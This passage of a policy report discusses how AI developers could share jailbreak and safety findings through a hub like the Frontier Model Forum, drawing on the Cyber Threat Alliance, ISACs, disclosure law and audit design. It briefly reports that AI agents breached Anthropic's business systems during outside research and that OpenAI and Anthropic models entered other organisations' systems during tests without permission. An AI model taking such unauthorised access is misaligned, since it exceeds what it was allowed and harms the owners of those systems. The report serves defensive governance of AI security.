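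AI developers could combine the two approaches. Testers would stop once a model had clearly given useful help, to avoid collecting more instructions than they need. They would keep the transcript on an isolated system and tell partners only the kind of task, the success rate and which safeguard failed. If a partner doubted the result, a specialist both sides accept could read the transcript. If the finding involved classified knowledge about weapons, the partners would have to go through government, for example CAISI and its national security taskforce.

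Such secrecy makes it easy for a company to exaggerate how frighteningly capable its model is and refuse to show the evidence. The specialist's check is therefore worth the effort even when the partners trust each other.

### When information reaches a government

Anyone can request a US federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency may withhold confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that information qualifies at least where its owner actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A developer should therefore get that promise in writing and mark each document before sending it. Meserole's request for guidance also covered this point, so developers evidently don't find the present rules clear enough.

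Other laws give firmer protection to some kinds of material. A company can keep security information about critical infrastructure out of public release by submitting it to the Department of Homeland Security under a special programme, with the required statement. The 2015 sharing act protects cyber threat indicators in a similar way. Neither protection clearly covers an evaluation of a model's biological knowledge.

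State laws can make disclosure to government compulsory. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the main New York terms:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
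| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

In California, a developer must also alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state exempts the reports from its public records law, though its emergency office will publish anonymised yearly summaries.

The duty to report under these laws depends on whether a critical safety incident has happened and involves the developer's own model, so sharing a finding doesn't create the duty by itself. But the developer may learn of an incident from a partner. If a rival sends convincing evidence that the developer's model has caused such an incident, the developer may have only 72 hours to tell New York. It couldn't meet that deadline if the agreement required ten days' notice before disclosing a partner's information.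 The agreement should let a recipient meet any legal deadline and tell the information's owner at the same time.

The Frontier Model Forum also warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if a company is expected to know the root cause by then. A developer can address this by sending the facts it has, marking what is uncertain and correcting the report later. Partners can help by separating what they observed from what they suspect, because an early guess may end up in a government file.

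### Cathedral and the protection of outside researchers

Outside researchers often have no agreement with the company they test. In October 2026, researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026), Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. The company accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

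Both companies could be right about the rules, because a researcher can act carefully, report privately and delete everything afterwards, but still enter a system that the bounty programme excludes. Following general research standards doesn't give anyone permission to enter a particular company's computers.

The difference can have serious consequences under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. A written promise from the company, usually called a safe harbour, gives researchers more certainty, and the Cathedral dispute suggests what it should specify.

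The promise should list the systems it covers, including software that suppliers run. Anthropic can't authorise an attack on another company's servers, so its main suppliers would have to agree or be excluded by name. The promise should also state whether researchers may use autonomous agents. An agent can move through several systems before anyone reads its first result, so the rules could require a full log of its actions and human approval before it enters each new system.

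Researchers also need to know when to stop. Opening one harmless test file can prove that an intruder could read a folder. Reading salary records or customers' details adds little proof and harms people who never agreed to take part. If researchers see personal data by accident, the rules should require them to report it promptly, make no further copies, and delete what they have once the company has confirmed what was exposed. The company may then have a duty to notify the people affected.

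The company and the researcher should both know in advance when the researcher may publish. If the company dislikes how the researcher describes the risk, it can publish its own account, but it shouldn't be able to withdraw protection. Someone independent should decide whether the researcher kept to the rules, and the researcher shouldn't lose all protection over a small, honest mistake. Otherwise a company could find a minor violation in almost any embarrassing report and use it to withdraw protection.

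AI developers have their own reasons to want clear rules. In the incidents disclosed in July, models from OpenAI and Anthropic entered other organisations' systems during tests without those organisations' permission. A developer that demands strict limits on outsiders' agents should expect the same limits to apply to its own test agents.

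## Governing the partnership and judging whether it works

Organisations that have signed an agreement still need somebody to decide who may join, who pays, and what happens to a member that takes findings but never shares any. Two firms can leave these decisions to a pair of managers, but a hub needs a governing body. That body should write its rules before the first dispute, because once a dispute starts, every member knows which rule would favour it.

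The FMF and the Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA), through which competing security firms exchange threat information, have made very different choices. Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec started the CTA in 2014 on a "handshake agreement", according to Unit 42's *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA*, and made it a formal organisation with Cisco and Check Point in 2017. Both bodies are US non-profits with the tax status of a business association, and both charge members fees, so the differences between them don't come from their legal form.

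| | FMF | CTA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Frontier developers with a record of safety and a clear intention to contribute | Firms that can connect to the sharing platform and meet a minimum |
| Contributions | Voluntary | Compulsory, with a score |
| Board | One person from each member, mostly policy staff | Mostly heads of threat research, products or technology, plus the CTA's president |
| Fees | No apparent public record of who pays what | Scaled to each member's revenue |
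| Expulsion | No apparent public rule | Possible for members that don't contribute |

### Who joins, who votes and who pays

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) sets out the conditions for joining the forum. Its *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer six months behind the leaders would normally pass that test. The safety condition leaves more room for argument, and if existing members judge an applicant's record, they are judging a competitor. A panel without ties to the members could decide instead, using a published list of documents, and give written reasons.

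The CTA's condition is easier to apply. The ISAO Standards Organization, which supports information-sharing groups, lists only two technical requirements for every CTA member: a connection to the platform and a minimum amount of sharing. SC Media's *Cyber Threat Alliance CEO and former White House cyber czar* reports that the alliance could expel freeloaders but had not done so by the time it passed 100 million shared items.

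Expulsion would be harder in a hub with six members. If five members vote on the sixth and need a two-thirds majority, four must agree, so two firms can block the expulsion of a member that contributes nothing. Automatic loss of access works better, because it needs no vote, is easy to reverse and doesn't require anybody to accuse a rival.

The FMF's revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six members paid equal shares, each would have paid $500,000 in 2025, and losing one would have cut the budget by a sixth. Members could commit their fees for three years at a time, so that none could threaten the next year's budget over a decision it disliked.

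Some bodies give larger funders more influence. Shadowserver (2022), a non-profit that scans the internet for signs of attack, offered sponsors votes on which kinds of honeypot, or decoy system, to set up. Sponsors got one vote for giving at least $10,000 and ten for giving at least $250,000, so votes rose more slowly than contributions. Urgent operational needs took priority over the votes. The arrangement seems acceptable for choosing research projects, but a hub shouldn't let money affect who receives a warning.

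The CTA partly separates these questions. *How threat intelligence is shared between vendors*, a forum post that quotes the alliance's membership page, describes a cheaper tier whose members can't sit on the board but still receive shared intelligence and can join the committee that deals with the scoring algorithm.

Board members' expertise matters as well as their votes. Most of the FMF's board members work on policy or public affairs, which helps in negotiations with lawyers and governments. The Cyber Threat Alliance's *Board of Directors* lists mainly technical leaders, who are more likely to hear from their own analysts if the shared material is useless. The FMF could get some of this benefit by giving a technical committee authority over categories, formats and deadlines.

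A hub's staff must be able to tell a paying member that it is breaking the rules. The FMF's executive director works under a board drawn entirely from the members, so a fixed term and a high bar for dismissal would make this easier. Staff should also be free to circulate a finding without the board's approval.

If a member suspects that a rival has used its finding to improve a product, the hub could immediately stop sending that member's material to the rival. An arbitrator the members chose in advance could then read both firms' records and decide within, say, 20 days.

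The rules should also cover what happens if the organisation running the partnership closes. In June 2025 the Meridian Institute, which managed the AI Safety Fund, announced that it was winding down. The FMF took over the fund and in November awarded more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. Government-funded bodies are also at risk. A speaker on the podcast *Collective defense under pressure* says that some sharing groups that depended on federal money have had their funding cut or eliminated, and that his own organisation had avoided depending on it. A new manager can take over a grant fund fairly easily, but members may not trust it with a store of working jailbreaks. The rules should therefore name a successor that every member has accepted, or require the hub to delete the material.

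### How the Cyber Threat Alliance keeps score

In many sharing schemes, large firms supply most of the information because they have the staff to collect it. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* warns that this can cause resentment, and the alliance's founders made contributions compulsory.

Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017) gives the original scoring rule. A member earned five points for each new indicator, such as a network address or a file's hash. It earned another ten for each piece of context, such as the group behind an attack or the industry it targeted. With n new indicators and c pieces of context, its score was

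5n + 10c.

Each member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day, and the scoring rewarded members for adding context to what they sent. A firm that sent bare network addresses needed 2,000 new ones, but a firm that attached three pieces of context to each address earned 35 points per address and needed only 286.

The alliance later moved to weekly grading. In *Threat intelligence Sharing in Practice*, Jenkins (2022) explains that members who score above the threshold get access to everything the others share. Members cannot submit anonymously, so a firm's name is attached to any poor intelligence it sends. Jenkins, then the CTA's chief analytic officer, counted nearly 300 million indicators since February 2017.

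ISACs often do the opposite. In many cases their members submit information anonymously (MITRE, 2017), which suits companies reporting attacks on themselves. AI developers are in a similar position when they report a jailbreak of their own model. Their hub could record who sent each finding and keep each member's score, but hide the sender's name from the other members.

In the game between rivals, automatic scoring makes it quicker to notice a member that sends nothing, but it can't show what a member holds back. Jenkins accepts that no CTA member shares everything. Some members share an indicator only after seeing it at several customers, and some customers don't let their security firm share malware samples from their networks.

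The CTA's formula would work badly for AI developers, because a new jailbreak with four pieces of context would earn 45 points while a list of 2,000 disposable addresses would earn 10,000. An AI hub could instead award points after recipients have tested a finding, for example ten for each member whose model it affects. A jailbreak that worked on three partners' models would then earn 30 points, and one that nobody could reproduce would earn none. Members should have to reach a points threshold rather than compete for rank, because ranking would give them a reason to deny that a rival's finding worked.

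A score can also leave out useful information. The formula gave no points for reporting that a firm had found nothing, but such reports helped during the WannaCry attack in 2017. Security teams were searching for the phishing emails that they assumed had spread the malware. CTA members compared notes and discovered that none of them had seen any, so they could look elsewhere.

It also does not explain why members share their research early. In *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it*, Jenkins describes how members send each other reports 24 to 72 hours before publication and trust recipients not to publish first. More than 215 reports had gone through this process. Jenkins credits this trust to regular meetings where members get to know each other, although he thinks the rules on contributions made it possible.

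### Evidence from older sharing schemes

Auditors have repeatedly examined CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a service that distributes indicators among government agencies and companies under the 2015 sharing act. DHS OIG (2022), the inspector general of CISA's parent department, found limited progress in improving information quality in 2019 and 2020. Participation and volume rose, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*, but the information wasn't always good enough to identify and stop threats.

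The inspector general's 2024 audit found that the number of participants in the service fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to teiss' *CISA Commits to Revitalising Threat Sharing System Following Watchdog Report*. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the sharing of indicators fell by 93% over the same period. Since participation fell by 56%, the average amount shared per participant must have fallen by about 84%.

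CISA partly blamed the decline on a large federal contributor that had stopped sharing, and The Washington Times (2024) links the programme's trouble to security concerns about CISA itself. The auditors also criticised the agency for doing too little to recruit and keep participants. It is unclear from the totals how much each cause contributed, but they show that a growing scheme can lose most of its volume within two years.

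AIS also gave recipients too little help with sorting indicators. Mondaq's *IG report finds cyber info sharing works but barriers remain* describes a separate report by several inspectors general that criticised the service for offering only "one all-inclusive feed". CISA's *AIS Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* describes how to attach an assessment and a confidence score to each indicator. These help recipients choose what to read, but unlike the CTA's score, they put no pressure on members that contribute nothing. In September 2025, DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* found that the agency still had no final plan for the service's future.

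A hub is worth more if its members see different attacks, and a study of commercial threat intelligence suggests that security firms do. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) analysed 420,173 indicators from 2013 to 2018 from two leading vendors, whose products they accessed through a customer. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the vendors had on average only 2.5% of file hashes, 2.8% of network addresses and 4.0% of domain names in common. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one was on average more than a month behind the other.

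The researchers also compared the vendors' indicators with four free feeds and found less than 1% of them in any of the feeds. They had picked free feeds whose entries often appear elsewhere and treated indicators as valid for 360 days, both of which should have increased the overlap. Earlier studies had also found that any two free feeds usually overlapped little, and never by more than 10%.

The overlap between two vendors' indicator lists can give a rough idea of how much each vendor misses. In the late 2018 data, the second vendor listed 13% of the first vendor's indicators, while the first listed 1.3% of the second's. If each list were a random sample of everything the attackers used, the second vendor would have seen about 13% of it and the first about 1.3%. Together they would have seen 1 − 0.87 × 0.987, or about 14%. Real lists aren't random samples, so the vendors' true coverage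 is higher if they watch different regions and lower if both tend to find the same conspicuous attacks. Some indicators may also be wrong, which would reduce the overlap even if neither vendor had missed an attack.

Customers worried surprisingly little about these gaps. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals, who mostly wanted to save their analysts' time and so valued small, carefully selected feeds.

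There is less research on how ISAC members behave. *Value of Information Sharing* (Skorupka and Boiney, 2018) draws on more than 30 MITRE assessments of organisations, several of them connected with sharing groups. Some organisations doubted that sharing was worth the risk, for example because they didn't know how others would use the information, while others doubted that it was worth the effort of filtering. The obstacles varied with each organisation's role and goals, so the research is more useful for deciding what to ask a member that isn't sharing than for predicting how many members will stop sharing.

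The lesson about analysts' time probably applies to AI developers, since their security teams are busy too. Losing a large contributor would also hurt an AI hub, and might hurt one with six members even more. The overlap figures are less relevant. Attackers can easily change addresses and file hashes, so two vendors may well catch different ones. But AI developers' findings may overlap more, because jailbreaks and distillation campaigns often affect several developers. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of this overlap.

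The CTA's members are also in a different kind of business from AI developers. They sell protection and can turn a partner's indicator into a better product within minutes, whereas an AI developer rarely wins a customer by blocking a jailbreak. Even among security firms, Daniel (2025) admits in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge*, the industry has struggled to sustain high-quality sharing under competitive pressure. Daniel runs the CTA, and most of the evidence for its success comes from its own staff and founders. They report how much members share, which is weak evidence of how many attacks the sharing stopped.

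### Measuring an exchange

Suppose four developers, A to D, share ten findings through a hub. The hub records the day on which the sender made each finding, the day it shared the finding, and the day on which the first partner had a defence in place:

| Finding | Sender | Found | Shared | First defence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 2 | 4 | Acted on |
| 2 | A | 3 | 4 | 9 | Acted on |
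| 3 | B | 5 | 12 | 14 | Acted on |
| 4 | A | 6 | 7 | – | Duplicate of 2 |
| 5 | C | 8 | 9 | 10 | Acted on |
| 6 | A | 10 | 11 | – | Partners tested it; no effect |
| 7 | B | 12 | 13 | 37 | Acted on |
| 8 | A | 15 | 16 | 20 | Acted on |
| 9 | A | 18 | 19 | – | No reply |
| 10 | B | 21 | 22 | – | Duplicate of 8 |

Two of the ten findings (20%) are duplicates of earlier ones. A duplicate from the same sender, such as finding 4, suggests poor record-keeping. Finding 10 came from a different developer, so it usefully confirms that the attack has spread.

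Partners acted on six of the eight distinct findings, or 75%. They also responded properly to finding 6, which they tested and found didn't affect them. The share of findings that got an answer is therefore seven out of eight, or 88%, which leaves only finding 9 to investigate.

**Time to defence.** For the six findings that led to a defence, the times from discovery were 3, 6, 9, 2, 25 and 5 days. The median is 5.5 days, and the 25 days for finding 7 raise the mean to 8.3. The hub should also split each time into the days before and after sharing, to show where delays occurred. B waited seven days to send finding 3, whereas the delay on finding 7 came after sharing, when the partners took 24 days to respond. The median leaves out findings that never led to a defence, so the hub should always publish it alongside the share of findings acted on.

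**Balance of contributions.** Without the duplicates, A sent five findings, B two, C one and D none. The "effective number" of contributors is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each member's share. Here it is 1/(0.625² + 0.25² + 0.125²), or about 2.1, compared with 4 if all members contributed equally. If the hub counts only findings that partners acted on, the number rises to 2.6, because two of A's five findings led to no defence. D may be a free-rider, or it may be a small company with little to report.

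These measures show how well the exchange runs, but not whether it prevents harm. To judge that, recipients need to record when an attack first reached them. If the attack in finding 1 reached a partner on day 10, that partner's defence, live since day 4, was six days early. If it had arrived on day 3, the warning would have come too late to prevent it. Over a year, the share of attacks that met a working defence would be better evidence of prevented harm than any count of shared findings.

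The hub should be careful about turning the measures into targets. A developer that must send five findings a month can split one jailbreak into five variants, and a recipient can raise the share of findings it acts on by blocking things unnecessarily.

### How failure shows

| Failure | Sign | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Members fall silent | A regular contributor sends nothing for months but keeps reading | Ask why, then suspend its access |
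| Noise | More duplicates; fewer findings get an answer | Filter earlier and let members choose categories |
| Leaks | A restricted finding turns up outside the group | Reduce the number of readers and trace the copy |
| Drift into commercial matters | Sales staff attend; agendas mention customers or launches | End the discussion and call the lawyers |
| Dominance by the largest funder | Projects follow its products; no vote goes against it | Cap its share of the budget |
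| Exclusion | Applications wait for months without a decision | Publish criteria and a deadline |

The hub should ask questions when a developer has reported no findings for a quarter rather than a month, because a short silence proves little. A developer that makes two findings a month on average, at random times, has a 14% chance of making none in a particular month (e⁻² ≈ 0.14), but only about a 0.2% chance of making none in three months.

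If the hub words a sensitive note slightly differently for each recipient, a leaked copy is easier to trace to the company that received it. The hub should tell members that it does this, since discovering secret marking could damage their trust.

The FMF has had the same six members since May 2024, all American companies, which is one possible sign of exclusion. Its planned trial with other frontier developers would still leave out most small and open-weight developers. A lower tier, like the CTA's, could admit them for a small fee and give them warnings about jailbreaks in return for help with testing.

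A partnership can have good reason to withhold one category of information from a company and still share others with it. The FMF could not sensibly send indicators of distillation to a laboratory that its members accuse of distillation. But it could still warn that laboratory about a jailbreak that makes models give advice on biological weapons, because the public is safer if every developer blocks it.

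### Private reassurance and public accountability

An industry body can reassure lawmakers without being accountable to them. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is funded by its members, who also supply its whole board. When the FMF launched, its *Our purpose* promised an advisory board with a "diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" to guide its strategy. The FMF's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the operating board. If lawmakers rely on channels such as the FMF's, as its director has urged, they need a way to check whether those channels work.

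The usual argument is that companies will speak openly only if nobody can punish them for what they reveal. European financial institutions designed their information exchange on this principle. The ECB's *CIISI-EU Community Rulebook* keeps regulatory reporting outside the exchange. Central banks can take part, but they must separate their security staff from colleagues who supervise financial firms. Without that separation, a bank that described a weakness to its peers might also be revealing it to its regulator.

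This is a strong argument for keeping findings confidential, but it gives little reason to keep the rules secret. The ECB's rulebook is public, and so is the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Charter*, which governs a sharing centre for US state and local governments and provides for members to comment on changes. The CTA's president told a newspaper how many points members had to earn. An attacker learns nothing useful from such rules, so the FMF could publish its own rules on admission, contributions and expulsion at very little risk.

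Yearly figures need more care, because in a group of six a detailed table might identify a company. The FMF could report with a six-month delay and give the number of members that contributed each quarter, the median time to a defence and the share of findings acted on. If only two members had contributed, readers would know that the exchange was failing but not who was responsible. The *2025 Impact Report* (2025) of the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that MITRE runs with industry members, gives a simple public count of 52 projects in six years. Counts like this let outsiders notice if the work stops, but they don't prove that it was useful.

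In March 2025 the FMF proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into those for the public, those for trusted experts and those to keep private. It could sort information about its own exchange in the same way.

Ball would give government a larger role. It would authorise and oversee several private bodies, and developers could choose to join one. A developer that met its body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Government oversight would give somebody outside the industry authority over the bodies, but they might compete for members by being lenient, a danger Ball tries to guard against. The scheme is also designed to oversee a developer's safety practices as a whole and would need a new law, whereas a threat exchange can start with something smaller.

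An outside auditor could check the exchange without publishing any findings. The auditor's most valuable task would be to look for what members hold back, which neither the CTA's score nor the measures above can detect. If the auditor picked 50 findings covered by the agreement at random from a developer's internal records, and the developer had shared 20 of them, the estimated sharing rate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a developer that shares nearly everything from one that shares very little. Because sharing is voluntary, a low rate wouldn't break the FMF's agreement, but the other members would want to know.

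The auditor would need security clearance from every member and the same duties of confidentiality as the hub's staff. It should publicly answer a fixed list of questions, including how many members share, whether recipients keep to the permitted uses and whether the hub treats applicants equally. As with joint research, members could ask for redactions but not for different conclusions. Members should appoint the auditor for a single fixed term and pay the whole fee in advance, because the public has little reason to trust a favourable report if members can dismiss the auditor after a critical one.
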